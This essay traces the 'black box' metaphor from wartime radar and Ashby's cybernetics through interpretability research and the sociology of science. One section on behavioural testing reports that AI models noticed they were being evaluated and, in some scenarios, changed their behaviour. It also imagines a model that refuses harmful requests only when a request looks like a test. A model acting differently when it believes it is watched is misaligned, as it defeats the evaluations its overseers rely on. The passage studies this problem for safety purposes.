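# The Black-Box Metaphor in Machine-Learning Interpretability and in Science Studies

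## The phrase and the two fields that use it

In the loosest sense, a black box is something people use or study without seeing what goes on inside it. Researchers in two fields speak of opening one. In machine-learning interpretability, this means describing the mechanism inside an AI model by finding out what its numbers do. In the sociology of science, it means tracing the history of a fact that everyone now accepts, including who doubted it, on what grounds, and how the dispute ended.

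### Where the phrase comes from

Several scholars trace the phrase to wartime radar. In autumn 1940 the scientist Henry Tizard led a British mission to the United States, carrying what Brittain (1985), in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, calls a "famous black tin trunk". The trunk held the cavity magnetron, a vacuum device that produces microwaves strong enough for radar. At the lower frequencies of earlier radar, an antenna small enough for an aircraft gave a poor picture. Microwaves could give a crew a map-like view of the ground even through cloud, according to the IEEE AESS's *History Column Tizard Mission*. Brittain writes that the British hesitated to show the Americans the design because they feared that German intelligence would get hold of it.

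The historian Philipp von Hilgers took this cargo as the prototype of the black box. In his reconstruction, which Geitz, Vater and Zimmer-Merkle (2020) summarise in *Black Boxes*, the physicist Edward Bowen carried the magnetron in a sealed black case, and the device had its own protection against being opened. Geitz and colleagues treat this as one of several stories and find another less adventurous and more plausible. In that story, Harold S. Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, devised a feedback circuit for amplifiers some years before the war, and "Black's box" was named after him.

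Neither story can account for the first use of the phrase, though it suited the magnetron. The etymological website Wordorigins, in its entry *black box* (2020), quotes a 1932 magazine article about the USS Utah, an old battleship that the US Navy had converted into a crewless target. An operator on a nearby destroyer steered it from "a little black box" with keys like a typewriter's. Manufacturers put electronic equipment in black metal housings, and people named the equipment after the housing. The phrase may be older still. The historian Dagmar Schäfer, in *Deep Time History*, cites an account of Guglielmo Marconi's wireless apparatus of the 1890s, which people at the time called his "secret box" or "black-box".

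The war seems to have added a more abstract use. In *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), an interview with Sina Najafi, the historian of science Peter Galison places the term in wartime radar work, where it meant a circuit that performed in a certain way without the user needing to understand its layout. An engineer drawing a radar set could draw a plain box for the amplifier, mark its inputs and outputs, and move on to the rest of the design.

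Ryder and Kircher (1949), in *Some Circuit Aspects of the Transistor*, show how deliberate this habit had become. The two engineers wanted to work out how circuits containing the transistor, then a new device, would behave. They wrote that its operation was reasonably well understood, but calculating its performance from the physics required many numbers that were hard to get. It was easier to measure voltages and currents at the terminals and use those measurements in ordinary circuit theory, since any box with the same electrical behaviour at its terminals would do the same job in the circuit.

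Secrecy and convenience were therefore both present from early on, often in the same object. Wordorigins also quotes a 1943 newspaper report on the gun sight of the American B-17 bomber, "a small black box packed with intricate machinery". The sight had been a military secret, and the gunner needed only to turn a dial and press a trigger to use it. Marconi's box is a purer case of secrecy, because publishing its contents was enough to explain it. When he published his first patent in 1897, people were surprised at how simple the contents were, and some wondered why nobody else had thought of them. These early examples support the complaint in the blog essay *All Boxes Are Black* that the functional definition and the history of secrecy "collapse into each other quite frequently".

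The aircraft flight recorder is called a black box because people used that term for any electronic unit in a housing. The recorder is orange so that searchers can find it.

Galison points out that thousands of engineers and scientists had worked with black-box systems by the end of the war, so the idea had a ready audience. Cyberneticians such as W. Ross Ashby and Norbert Wiener turned it into a general method for studying machines, animals and people. The phrase then spread far beyond engineering. Geitz and colleagues found many titles in library catalogues about opening the black box of some subject, but very little on the concept itself, and no entry for it in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. They remark that the phrase has itself become a black box, because people use it everywhere and it does its job, but few ask exactly what it means.

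### Neural networks and interpretability

Interpretability researchers usually use "black box" to mean a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call AI. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules line by line. The makers of a neural network write a long series of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure then finds values for those numbers.

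The program turns its input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. For example, a unit that receives the numbers 3 and 1 and has the weights 0.5 and −2 gets a total of 0.5 × 3 + (−2) × 1 = −0.5. A common rule replaces any negative total with zero, so this unit would pass on 0. If the second number were 0 instead of 1, the total would be 1.5, and the unit would pass that on. The numbers that units pass on are called activations. Each later layer uses the previous layer's activations as its input, and the last layer produces an answer. In a language model, the answer is a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next.

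Training sets the weights. It gives the network an example, measures how far its answer is from the right one, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that does. It repeats this an enormous number of times. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. Large language models have billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion.

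Anyone who has the weights can print any of them and record any activation. But the −2 in the example has no label to explain its purpose, and nobody can follow billions of multiplications and work out why a model recommended turning down a particular loan. A system has opacity for a person who does not know, or cannot follow, what matters about how it works. Neural networks are unusual among machines in being opaque to the people who made them.

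Interpretability research tries to make the workings of such models understandable to people. Part of the field produces post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a finished model's behaviour generated by a separate method. One method scores the entries in a loan application by how much each contributed to the model's decision. Another builds a surrogate model, a simpler model such as a short list of rules, which imitates the complex one and which people read in its place. Both methods can be used without working out what the original model's weights do.

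Mechanistic interpretability looks for the parts inside a network and how they jointly produce its behaviour. Suppose a researcher notices that a certain pattern of activations appears whenever a text mentions Paris. That is only a correlation, so the researcher replaces the pattern with the one for Rome and checks whether the model, asked which country the city is in, now answers Italy. If it does, the researcher has some grounds for saying what the pattern does. Both kinds of work are called opening the black box, though only mechanistic interpretability literally looks inside.

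### Science studies and the sociology of scientific knowledge

Science studies, also called science and technology studies (STS), is the empirical study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology. Its researchers spend months in laboratories watching scientists work, interview the parties to a controversy, read notebooks and letters, or follow a machine from the first sketch to the shop.

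The founders of the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK), a branch of science studies that began in Britain in the 1970s, were reacting against a division of labour between sociologists and philosophers. Earlier sociologists of science, of whom the American Robert Merton was the most influential, had mainly studied science as a profession, including how scientists compete for credit, which norms they hold each other to, and how institutions reward them. They mostly left the content of scientific theories to philosophers, who usually held that evidence and logic were enough to explain true or rational beliefs and that social causes were needed only to explain false or irrational ones.

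David Bloor and his colleagues in Edinburgh objected to explaining false scientific beliefs by personal and social causes but true ones by their truth. For example, a historian might write that the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley clung to phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, because of his temperament and loyalties, and that Antoine Lavoisier came to believe in oxygen because oxygen is real. But neither man could consult later chemistry. Each had experiments, instruments, training, allies and commitments he was reluctant to give up, and Bloor wanted historians to explain both beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Critics took this to mean that evidence makes no difference to what scientists believe, a reading Bloor denied.

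This approach focuses on the period when a question is still open, because the causes are easiest to see then. Rivals attack each other's instruments and argue over assumptions that nobody would mention in a textbook. Then the dispute ends, which scholars in the field call closure, and people start to use the answer without going back over how they got it. Black-boxing, a term popularized largely by the French sociologist Bruno Latour, is the social process by which a fact or machine comes to be used this way.

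Black-boxing can occur without a famous controversy being settled first, and it can be temporary. Schäfer describes a study by the historians Robert W. Smith and Joseph N. Tatarewicz of the planning of NASA's space telescope, which involved dozens of groups, committees and companies. Each community of experts treated the others' knowledge as reliable so that it could concentrate on its own part. As planning went on, the participants could reopen these provisional boxes and change what was in them. This required no secrecy, and each part had people who understood it well.

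### Four senses

Between them, the engineers, the sociologists and the interpretability researchers use the phrase in four senses:

- Input-output sense: a system that people study only through what goes in and what comes out. A programmer calls a square-root function without knowing how it finds the root.
- Settlement sense: a fact, method or device whose making and disputes people have forgotten because it now works or they accept it. A nurse reads a thermometer without a thought for the old arguments over how to measure heat.
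- Secrecy sense: a system whose owner keeps its workings from outsiders. A credit-scoring company does not publish its formula.
- Complexity sense: a system that people can fully inspect but cannot understand. Anyone can download the weights of some neural networks, and having them does not explain the answers.

One object can be a black box in several of these senses, at once or in turn. In 1940 the magnetron was a black box in the secrecy sense. An engineer fitting it into a radar set could treat it as one in the input-output sense, as a source of microwaves of a certain strength. Magnetrons now heat the food in microwave ovens, and they are black boxes in the settlement sense because the ovens' owners have no reason to think about their history. The magnetron does not fit the complexity sense, since physicists who had one could work out how it operated. An AI model that a company rents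 out over the internet can fit all four. Publishing the model's weights would end the secrecy but not the complexity, a difference that the sociologist Jenna Burrell brought out in her work on opaque algorithms.

Everyday usage does not separate the senses this way. *Looking inside the black box* (2025) examines 288 German-language press articles from 2020 to 2022, eight picked at random for each month, and sorts their uses of the phrase into four categories: a technical term, something people cannot understand, something that deliberately obscures matters, and concealment with malicious intent. The last two are both forms of secrecy, a meaning that was familiar well before AI became the usual example. Vanderbilt (2002), in *Black Box*, quotes the director of the American Civil Liberties Union calling Echelon, the US National Security Agency's eavesdropping system, a black box because "we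 really don't know what is inside it". None of the four German categories corresponds to the settlement sense, which suggests that it is used mostly by scholars. An interpretability researcher who learned the phrase from colleagues and newspapers may never have encountered that sense.

The phrase's different meanings matter for explanation. People who think of a model as a secret may be satisfied when its owner publishes documents about it. People who think of it as too complex to follow will not find documents enough, and will want an explanation of the mechanism that a person can understand. A sociologist may accept neither, and ask who decided what the model should do and which objections were dropped along the way. It is an open question how far the metaphor affects what each of them counts as an adequate explanation. The different meanings may also matter in practice, because interpretability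 researchers and science-studies scholars increasingly study the same AI systems. It is not obvious whether sharing a phrase with several meanings makes it harder for them to develop shared methods or is merely untidy.

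## Systems known only by their inputs and outputs

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, could not look inside his patients' working brains. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) devoted a chapter to what he called the Problem of the Black Box. An engineer has a sealed box with terminals for input and output, and he has to work out what he can about its contents by applying any voltage he likes and watching what comes out. Ashby wrote that the problem sometimes arose literally, when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it. He thought that a doctor testing the speech of a patient with brain damage was in much the same position, and so was a child learning to work a door handle.

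Ashby kept the black box sealed, "at least temporarily", because he wanted to know which facts about its contents an experimenter can discover from outside and which they cannot.

### Ashby's protocol

Ashby asked his readers to imagine a box that had just fallen from a flying saucer, so that they could assume nothing about it. The experimenter first chooses which inputs to use and which outputs to watch. He then keeps a dated record, which Ashby called a protocol. He pushes a switch, and the box's steady hum rises from 240 to 480 cycles a second. He presses a button by accident, and the box warms by 20°C. Skill does not help at this stage because he knows nothing about the box, so he may as well choose his inputs by throwing a die.

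Ashby then gave a short coded protocol for a box with two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a | a | a | a | a | b | b | b | a |
| Output | g | j | f | f | f | f | h | h | h |

The record continues without a break:

| Time | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
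| Input | a | b | a | b | b | a | b | a |
| Output | j | f | h | j | f | h | j | f |

To look for a rule, the experimenter notes which output followed each pair of input and output. At time 1 the input was a and the output was g, and the next output was j. At time 2 the input was a and the output was j, and the next output was f. The seventeen entries give sixteen such changes, which he can sort into a table.

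| Output now | Next output, if the input is a | Next output, if the input is b |
|---|---|---|
| f | f (seen 3 times) | h (seen 3 times) |
| g | j (seen once) | never observed |
| h | j (seen 3 times) | h (seen twice) |
| j | f (seen twice) | f (seen twice) |

Whenever the same situation recurred, the same result followed, so the experimenter can treat the box as a machine whose next output depends only on its present output and the input. He can also predict the results of experiments he has not tried. If the output is j and he holds the input at b, he should see f, then h for as long as he holds it there.

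If the repeats had disagreed, Ashby would have given the experimenter two options. He could look for something he had failed to record, like a chemist whose results make sense once he accounts for traces of chloride. Or he could give up predicting single steps and look for regularities in the averages over long stretches.

One cell of the table is empty because the input was never b while the output was g. The experimenter cannot fill it now, because the output was g only at the very start and g never appears in the table as a next output, so no sequence of inputs will bring it back. Ashby called such a state inaccessible, and one of his examples was a new type of enemy mine that explodes while someone is investigating it. Four different machines fit the protocol equally well, one for each letter that could go in the empty cell, and more work on this box cannot determine which of them it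 is. (A later table in Ashby's chapter has an f in that cell, which nothing in the protocol supports.) A second box of the same kind might help if it also started at g. Similarly, psychologists studying learning take a new rat because they cannot return a trained one to its untrained state.

Ashby concluded that an experimenter studying a box with given inputs and outputs can learn whatever can be obtained by rearranging the protocol (the record of those inputs and outputs), "all that, and nothing more".

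### Different machines with the same behaviour

A complete table would still not tell the experimenter how the box works. Ashby compared two machines. In one, a person turns an axle, which acts through a spring on a heavy wheel dipping into a trough of liquid, and a dial shows how far the wheel has turned. In the other, a person sets a voltage, current flows through a coil, a resistor and a capacitor, and a meter adds up the current that has passed. With well-chosen parts, both machines follow the same equation:

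m·z″ + k·z′ + s·z = w

Here w is the input, z is the output, z′ is how fast z is changing, and z″ is how fast z′ is changing. The constants m, k and s depend on the wheel, liquid and spring in one machine and on the electrical parts in the other. If someone covers the middle of both machines, no series of tests, however long, will show which is which.

Ashby called two machines isomorphic if someone can pair off their inputs and states, one to one, so that one machine's table of state changes turns into the other's. A lamp that one button turns on and off is isomorphic to a garage door that one button opens and closes, because replacing "on" with "open" and "off" with "closed" turns the lamp's table into the door's. Engineers had already used this when a heavy machine was awkward to test or not yet built, since they could build the matching circuit and read the answer from its meter. But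 isomorphism also limits the experimenter, who can identify a machine only up to an isomorphism.

Sometimes the labels match as well and only the wiring differs. Ashby cited a result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that an unlimited number of switching networks can produce any given behaviour. Logic gates, the small switches in computers, are a simple example. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Suppose an engineer wants a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two signals, A and B, is 1.

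She could build an "either but not both" circuit. An OR gate checks whether at least one signal is 1, an AND gate followed by a NOT gate checks that they are not both 1, and a final AND gate combines the two results. She could also build a "one without the other" circuit, in which one part checks for A without B, another checks for B without A, and an OR gate combines the results.

| A | B | A or B | Not both | **Output: either but not both** | A without B | B without A | **Output: one without the other** |
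|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

A tester can try all four possible inputs, and the two output columns agree every time. The columns between them differ, but they record internal signals that the tester cannot see.

She could tell the circuits apart by timing them or measuring their power use, but that would add outputs to her list, which for Ashby amounts to studying a new box. She could also open the circuits and interfere with them. If she forces the "not both" signal to stay at 1, the "either but not both" circuit wrongly outputs 1 when A and B are both 1. If she forces the "A without B" signal to stay at 0, the "one without the other" circuit wrongly outputs 0 when only A is 1. Mechanistic interpretability researchers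 interfere in the same way when they swap one pattern of activations for another.

The empty cell is a gap in the tester's knowledge of what the box will do, whereas with the two circuits she knows exactly what each will do but not how. She can use a circuit without knowing its wiring, but she would need to know the wiring to repair it.

### Boxes too large to record or partly hidden

The protocol method quickly becomes slow as systems grow, because its table has a cell for every pairing of an input with an output, and nobody could fill them all for a brain or an economy. Later in the chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby recommends giving up on knowing the whole system and looking for a smaller description that is complete in itself. For example, the rule that an even number times any whole number is even covers only a small part of arithmetic, but covers that part completely.

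His example is a machine with five states and no input. With numbers in place of his letters, state 1 changes to 5, 3 changes to 1, 4 changes to 2, and 2 and 5 stay as they are. Suppose an observer cannot tell 1 from 4, or 2 from 5. He sees only three states: K (really 1 or 4), L (really 3) and M (really 2 or 5). For him K always changes to M, L always changes to K, and M never changes, so he sees a simpler machine that is fully predictable. Another observer groups 1, 2 and 3 together as P, and 4 and 5 as Q. For him P sometimes changes to Q and sometimes does not, and he may decide that the machine is erratic, although the irregularity comes only from how he groups the states.

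So the questions have to suit the description. A beginner who studies a cluster of 20,000 stars might want to know the path of every star. Ashby pointed out that the answer would fill many volumes with numbers, and the beginner would then realise he had wanted something simpler, such as whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread into a disc.

In other cases, part of the box is hidden. Ashby described a calculator that produces a 1 or a 2 depending on how a spot on its magnetic tape is magnetised, which depends on whether the operator closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape can predict the result from its present state, but one who cannot has to know what the operator did, and will insist that the machine has a memory. Similarly, a visitor who sees a friend's dog cringe when a car passes cannot make sense of it until the friend explains that a car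 ran over the dog six months earlier. Ashby concluded that memory is partly a relation between a system and its observer, and that people use the idea to explain behaviour when they cannot see everything relevant to it.

### How other cyberneticians used the box

Cyberneticians had different ideas of the black box. Petrick (2020), in *Building the Black Box*, traces the idea through their publications and private papers of the 1950s and 1960s, and finds that it changed as they carried it from field to field. It began as an unnamed notion of inputs and outputs and later became a digital representation of the brain. She relates this variety to the different goals of the scientists who worked under the name of cybernetics.

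Ashby also built a black box. The index to his journal has a card headed *Black box, problem of the*, with an entry that reads "My Black Box built". *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) suggests, based on the journal, that Ashby may have meant the device as an example of the environment in which an artificial brain would have to operate.

Norbert Wiener came to the subject through his wartime work on a device to predict an enemy aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. Galison describes how Wiener began to see the predictor as a model of the enemy pilot's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and eventually of much of nature. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961; first edition 1948), Wiener compared the black box with a "white box". Both turn an input signal into an output signal in a definite way. The experimenter need not know the structure that does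 this in a black box, while the builder of a white box chose its structure to get a particular relation between input and output.

Wiener proposed building a white box that copies a black one. The experimenter feeds the same random signal into the unknown box and into a set of simple, known components, multiplies the unknown box's output by each component's output, and averages each product over a long time. Suppose the box's output is always 2 times the current input plus 3 times the previous one, and the experimenter, who doesn't know this, feeds it a random series of +1s and −1s. He multiplies each output by the current input and averages the results. The current input's part contributes 2, because +1 and −1 both square to 1, and the previous input's part averages out to zero, because successive inputs are unrelated. The average is therefore 2. When he multiplies by the previous input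 instead, the average is 3. He can then use these averages to mix his components into a box that behaves like the unknown one and whose structure he understands completely.

But he understands only the structure of the box he built, and the unknown box may contain nothing that resembles its components. Two logic circuits, for example, can give the same outputs with different wiring. A surrogate model is a white box in Wiener's sense, so its structure may also differ from that of the model it imitates.

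The philosopher Mario Bunge published a general mathematical theory of black boxes in 1963. It treats each input and output as a channel between the box and its environment, and allows the response to depend on the input in complicated ways. His simplest cases are a box that passes on exactly what it receives, one that weakens it and one that amplifies it. Bunge saw the theory as an extension of a method in particle physics that relates the particles entering a collision to those leaving it without describing what happens in between. He thought it could apply to anything that exchanges something with its surroundings, including a living thing or a society. He also called it superficial, because it ignores the structure of the box and the nature of what goes in and out, and said he had built it to show what such an approach can and cannot do.

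The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, another member of the cybernetic circle, treated the black box as a convention. In an imagined conversation between a father and daughter, the father says that a black box is an agreement among scientists to stop trying to explain things at a certain point, usually for the time being. Engineers label the box with what its parts are supposed to do, he says, but the label does not explain how they do it. He puts gravity and instinct in the same class. On this account, nothing about the object makes it a black box, and scientists could start explaining it again whenever they liked. Bateson's view is close to the settlement sense, though he was writing about mechanisms rather than forgotten disputes.

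### Whether to leave the box shut

Ashby gave a practical argument for studying systems without opening them. He held that all real objects are black boxes and that people have always managed with them. This includes the bicycle, which people think of as the opposite of a black box because they can see every part that connects the pedals to the wheels. Nobody sees the forces that hold the metal together, and a child can learn to ride knowing only that pushing the pedals makes the wheels go round. People can even build with black boxes, because an engineer who has a complete table for each of several boxes and knows how they are connected can work out what the whole assembly will do without opening any of them.

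In an interview, The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, the historian of science Andrew Pickering contrasts the outlook of the modern sciences, which try to open black boxes, with that of cybernetics, which asks how to get along in a world full of them. The management theorist Stafford Beer took the cybernetic approach far enough to try using the life of a pond to control a factory. A pond already keeps itself in balance, so Beer hoped to connect it to the factory and let it balance the factory too, without first having to understand the pond.

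Behaviourism, which dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century, studied people and animals by their inputs and outputs, without trying to look inside. Its founder, John B. Watson, wanted psychologists to stop asking people to report on their own minds, because such reports disagreed and nobody could check them. B. F. Skinner put rats and pigeons in chambers where pressing a lever or pecking a disc could bring food, and found that the rate of responses changed with the pattern of rewards in regular, repeatable curves. He did not deny that animals have inner states, but he thought they did not help explain behaviour, because a psychologist who says that a rat eats because it is hungry still has to find out what made it hungry. Once she knows that it has gone without food for a day, she can explain the eating without mentioning hunger.

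Critics objected that this treats a limit of the method as a fact about the animal. The classic case is an experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930. They put rats in a maze once a day. Rats that always found food at the end made fewer and fewer mistakes, while rats that never found any improved much less. A third group found no food until the eleventh day, and until then did about as badly as the rats that never found food. Within a day or so of their first meal, they did about as well as the rats that had always found it. They must have learned the maze during the unrewarded days, though their behaviour barely showed it. A psychologist who identified learning with improvement and stopped the experiment on the tenth day would have concluded that they had learned almost nothing.

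Skinner could have replied that the rats' history still explains what they did. Ashby's account of memory supports him up to a point, since an observer who cannot see the tape can compensate by knowing the past, but only if they know the right part of it. The linguist Noam Chomsky, reviewing Skinner's book on language in 1959, doubted that anyone could do this for human speech. He thought that predicting what a complex organism will do requires knowledge of its internal structure as well as its history.

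Ashby was more careful than the behaviourists about where the limit lies. He wrote that the protocol contains all the knowledge a person can get from a box *with given inputs and outputs*, and somebody else may be able to see more. The observer who cannot see the tape is right that he needs the operator's history, but he would be wrong to add that nothing in the calculator stores it. The sociologist Richard Whitley later used "black boxism" as a reproach to colleagues who likewise studied science from the outside.

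### Testing AI models by their behaviour

Much of the testing of AI models closely follows Ashby's method. The tester enters text, records the output and looks for regularities. A language model is in one respect easier to test than a rat, because its weights stay fixed between conversations. If it keeps no notes from earlier sessions, the tester can begin from any possible starting state, return to exactly that state as often as she likes, and change one word at a time.

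Testers cannot record a language model's output for every possible input. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and pieces of words, the number of possible inputs 100 pieces long is 50,000 to the 100th power, or roughly a 1 followed by 470 zeros. Testers therefore use samples, which can miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer in 10,000 test conversations. If its true rate of harmful answers were 3 in 10,000, this result would occur only about 5% of the time, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. A service that handles a million conversations a day could still produce almost 300 harmful answers daily. The calculation also holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of the ones people will have with the model.

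A model's outputs in tests may not show how it behaves in ordinary use if it can distinguish the two. For example, one model might refuse to help with a crime whoever asks, while another refuses only when the request looks like a test. Both would give the same result in every test that looks like one, so running more of these tests would not show how the models differ in ordinary use.

Current models can notice that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an evaluation.

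A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. But according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's own 2026 risk report found that in some scenarios its models recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The size of that change is harder to establish. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of it for Mythos 5.2.

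Ashby's first remedy for a box that does not behave consistently was to record another variable. Testers can do this by noting whether the model mentions that it might be in a test and comparing its behaviour when it does and does not. They can also make the tests more realistic, as Anthropic does by building some of its scenarios from records of real work inside the company. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, and a tester who sees only the text then cannot sort the results. Unlike the observer who cannot see the tape, she has no earlier event to look up that would tell her what she is missing.

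## Settled facts and machines in science studies

Sociologists of science first used the phrase "black box" to criticise one another. In 1972 Richard Whitley accused other sociologists of "black boxism". They might count what went into research, such as money and trained people, and what came out, such as papers and prizes, but they did not study how scientists decide what to believe. Paßmann and Boersma, in *Unknowing Algorithms*, quote Whitley's complaint that any study of these internal processes "is declared taboo". Whitley's reference list includes Bunge's mathematical theory of black boxes, so he probably took the phrase from the cyberneticians without changing its meaning.

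Ten years later Karin Knorr Cetina, a sociologist who had watched scientists at work in a Californian research centre, still called the production of knowledge a black box to social studies of science. By then she and several others had observed that production directly, and their observations changed the meaning of the phrase.

### Facts that cost too much to question

In 1975 Bruno Latour began about two years of observation at a Salk Institute laboratory in California that studied brain hormones. Someone there told him that 99.9% of the scientific literature was meaningless, and he kept hearing versions of the remark. The scientists wanted to produce a few statements that other people would rely on. In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) sympathised with Whitley but thought he had missed a crucial point. Scientists spend most of their own time making black boxes, by separating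 a piece of knowledge from the circumstances in which they produced it. On this view, sociologists can study how scientists make black boxes.

Much of the work of settling a fact shows in how scientists phrase it. Scientists who say "X exists" leave out who found it and how. Saying "experiments show that X exists" invites questions about the experiments, and saying "people have claimed that experiments show that X exists" invites questions about the people. Scientists drop these qualifications as they grow confident and put them back when they want to cast doubt. TU Delft's *Laboratory Life*, a summary for students of Latour and Woolgar's book, describes the last step, which the two called splitting and inversion. Scientists start with a statement, then speak of it and the thing it describes as separate, and finally treat the thing as having come first.

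The book centres on TRF, a substance the brain releases to trigger the release of another hormone. For years, "TRF" was little more than a label for whatever in a brain extract produced a certain effect in a test. In 1969 chemists worked out its structure, partly with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by weighing their fragments. Other laboratories could then obtain synthetic TRF and use it to study other things.

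A sceptic could still have disputed the structure, but only by disputing the mass spectrometer and the physics behind it. Latour and Woolgar thought this was possible in principle but would take so much work that nobody would try, except perhaps in a scientific revolution. They added that the instrument was more powerful than an older and cheaper technique for separating chemicals, but no more truthful. A chemist could agree about the work involved and still reject the claim about truthfulness. Doubting the mass spectrometer is hard because the doubter would have to explain away thousands of other results that fit together, and that is also a reason to believe the instrument.

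Not every accepted statement is accepted because it is hard to challenge. The same book reports that colleagues carefully checked each of the group's papers on somatostatin, a hormone that mattered for treating diabetes, while any paper on endorphin, however wild, was initially taken as fact. Less depended on the answer for endorphin, and few people bothered to object.

### The instruments nobody argues about

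This is easier to see in physics, because a single experiment can rely on several instruments, some more established than others. Trevor Pinch, a British sociologist, studied Raymond Davis's attempt to detect neutrinos from the Sun. Nuclear fusion in the Sun's core should produce vast numbers of these particles, nearly all of which pass straight through the Earth.

Davis put 400,000 litres of dry-cleaning fluid in a tank deep in a South Dakota mine, where the rock shielded it from cosmic rays. Occasionally a neutrino should turn a chlorine atom in the fluid into a radioactive argon atom. After about a month, Davis flushed out the argon with helium, trapped it on very cold charcoal and put it in a small Geiger counter, which clicked when an atom decayed. Because some clicks came from the counter itself, he recorded the energy of each pulse and how quickly it rose, plotted the pulses on a graph,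 and counted only those inside a marked area. One published result was 0.32 ± 0.08 argon atoms a day. Over the years, the measurements came to about a third of what theorists had predicted.

In *Observer la nature, ou observer les instruments*, the French version of a 1985 article, Pinch asked what Davis had observed. Several answers were correct, and each took more for granted than the one before.

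| What Davis could report | What he would have to take for granted |
|---|---|
| Points on a graph | He can tell one point from another |
| Argon atoms | Also: the counter separates argon from background clicks, and the helium collects the argon |
| Neutrinos from the Sun | Also: the theory of how often neutrinos strike chlorine, and the Sun as their source |

A report about points is safe but almost useless, while a report about the Sun is interesting but gives critics more to dispute. Davis's critics challenged his report at different levels. The physicist P. Bandyopadhyay proposed a different theory of how neutrinos interact with matter, in which far fewer would strike chlorine. If his theory had been accepted, Davis would still have counted argon atoms, but his results would have been evidence about that theory instead of the Sun. K. C. Jacobs suggested that the fluid might form long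 molecules that trapped the argon in the tank. If that had been accepted, Davis's $600,000 experiment would have been a study of argon chemistry instead of the Sun. Neither critic persuaded many colleagues.

In *Conclusion — Evidential Contexts and Social Contexts* (1986), Pinch calls the Geiger counter and the chart recorder black boxes. Nobody seriously challenged them, physicists use them all the time, and nobody at the forefront of the subject runs an experiment to learn something new about chart recorders. He does not think they have any special guarantee. Every instrument was once an "open box", and a historian can reopen it by studying the disputes among its first users. Pinch gives the example of the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who went back to Galileo's first use of the telescope, when people could reasonably doubt that a tube that worked on distant ships also worked on the sky.

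Davis's detector was not yet a black box. Pinch thought that neutrino "telescopes" might one day become standard equipment, as optical telescopes are. Closing the box would also have settled what the apparatus was for. If Jacobs had won the dispute, its lower stages would have become a device for trapping argon.

In his doctoral thesis, *The development of solar-neutrino astronomy*, Pinch (1982) concluded that scientific knowledge is "thoroughly socially constituted", and in the later article he held that such disputes end through negotiation. The neutrino dispute ended in 2001 and 2002, when physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada showed that neutrinos change type on their way from the Sun. Davis's tank could detect only one type, so both his count and the prediction about the Sun had been roughly right. He shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in Physics. A sociologist can point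 out that physicists first had to agree that the Canadian detector was sound, but "negotiation" is an odd word for a process in which a new instrument counted the missing particles.

### The double helix and the computer

Latour's *Science in Action* (1987) begins in an office at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in October 1985. John Whittaker, a visiting computer scientist, switches on his Eclipse MV/8000 computer and brings up a three-dimensional picture of DNA. He is writing programs to relate the shape of the molecule to the thousands of genetic sequences that biologists publish each year. His worries include whether the institute will renew his fellowship and whether his programs can cope with millions of units of DNA, but not the double helix or the computer. If he wants to know something about either, he looks it up in a textbook or manual.

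Latour then goes back to the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge in 1951. James Watson and Francis Crick do not know whether DNA is a helix, whether it has two strands or three, or whether its backbone runs along the inside or the outside. Their boss wants them to work on something else. The X-ray pictures they need are in London with Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin, and Franklin would rather take better pictures than build models.

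Later the chemist Linus Pauling produces a three-stranded structure. Watson and Crick notice that it lacks the hydrogen atoms needed to hold the strands together. Since Pauling is the best chemist in the world, they consider whether he has overturned the chemistry of acids. They decide, partly from the tone of his manuscript, that he has blundered, and estimate that they have up to six weeks before he is working on the structure at full speed again.

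Watson next tries pairing each of DNA's four bases with another of the same kind, copying their shapes from textbooks. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shares the office, tells him that the textbooks are wrong. With the shapes Donohue recommends, adenine fits thymine and guanine fits cytosine, and the two pairs have the same outline. The pairing also explains the puzzling fact that DNA always contains as much adenine as thymine and as much guanine as cytosine, and it suggests how the molecule could copy itself. Wilkins likes the model after a minute's look. He and Franklin soon report that their X-ray data support it, and Pauling accepts it too.

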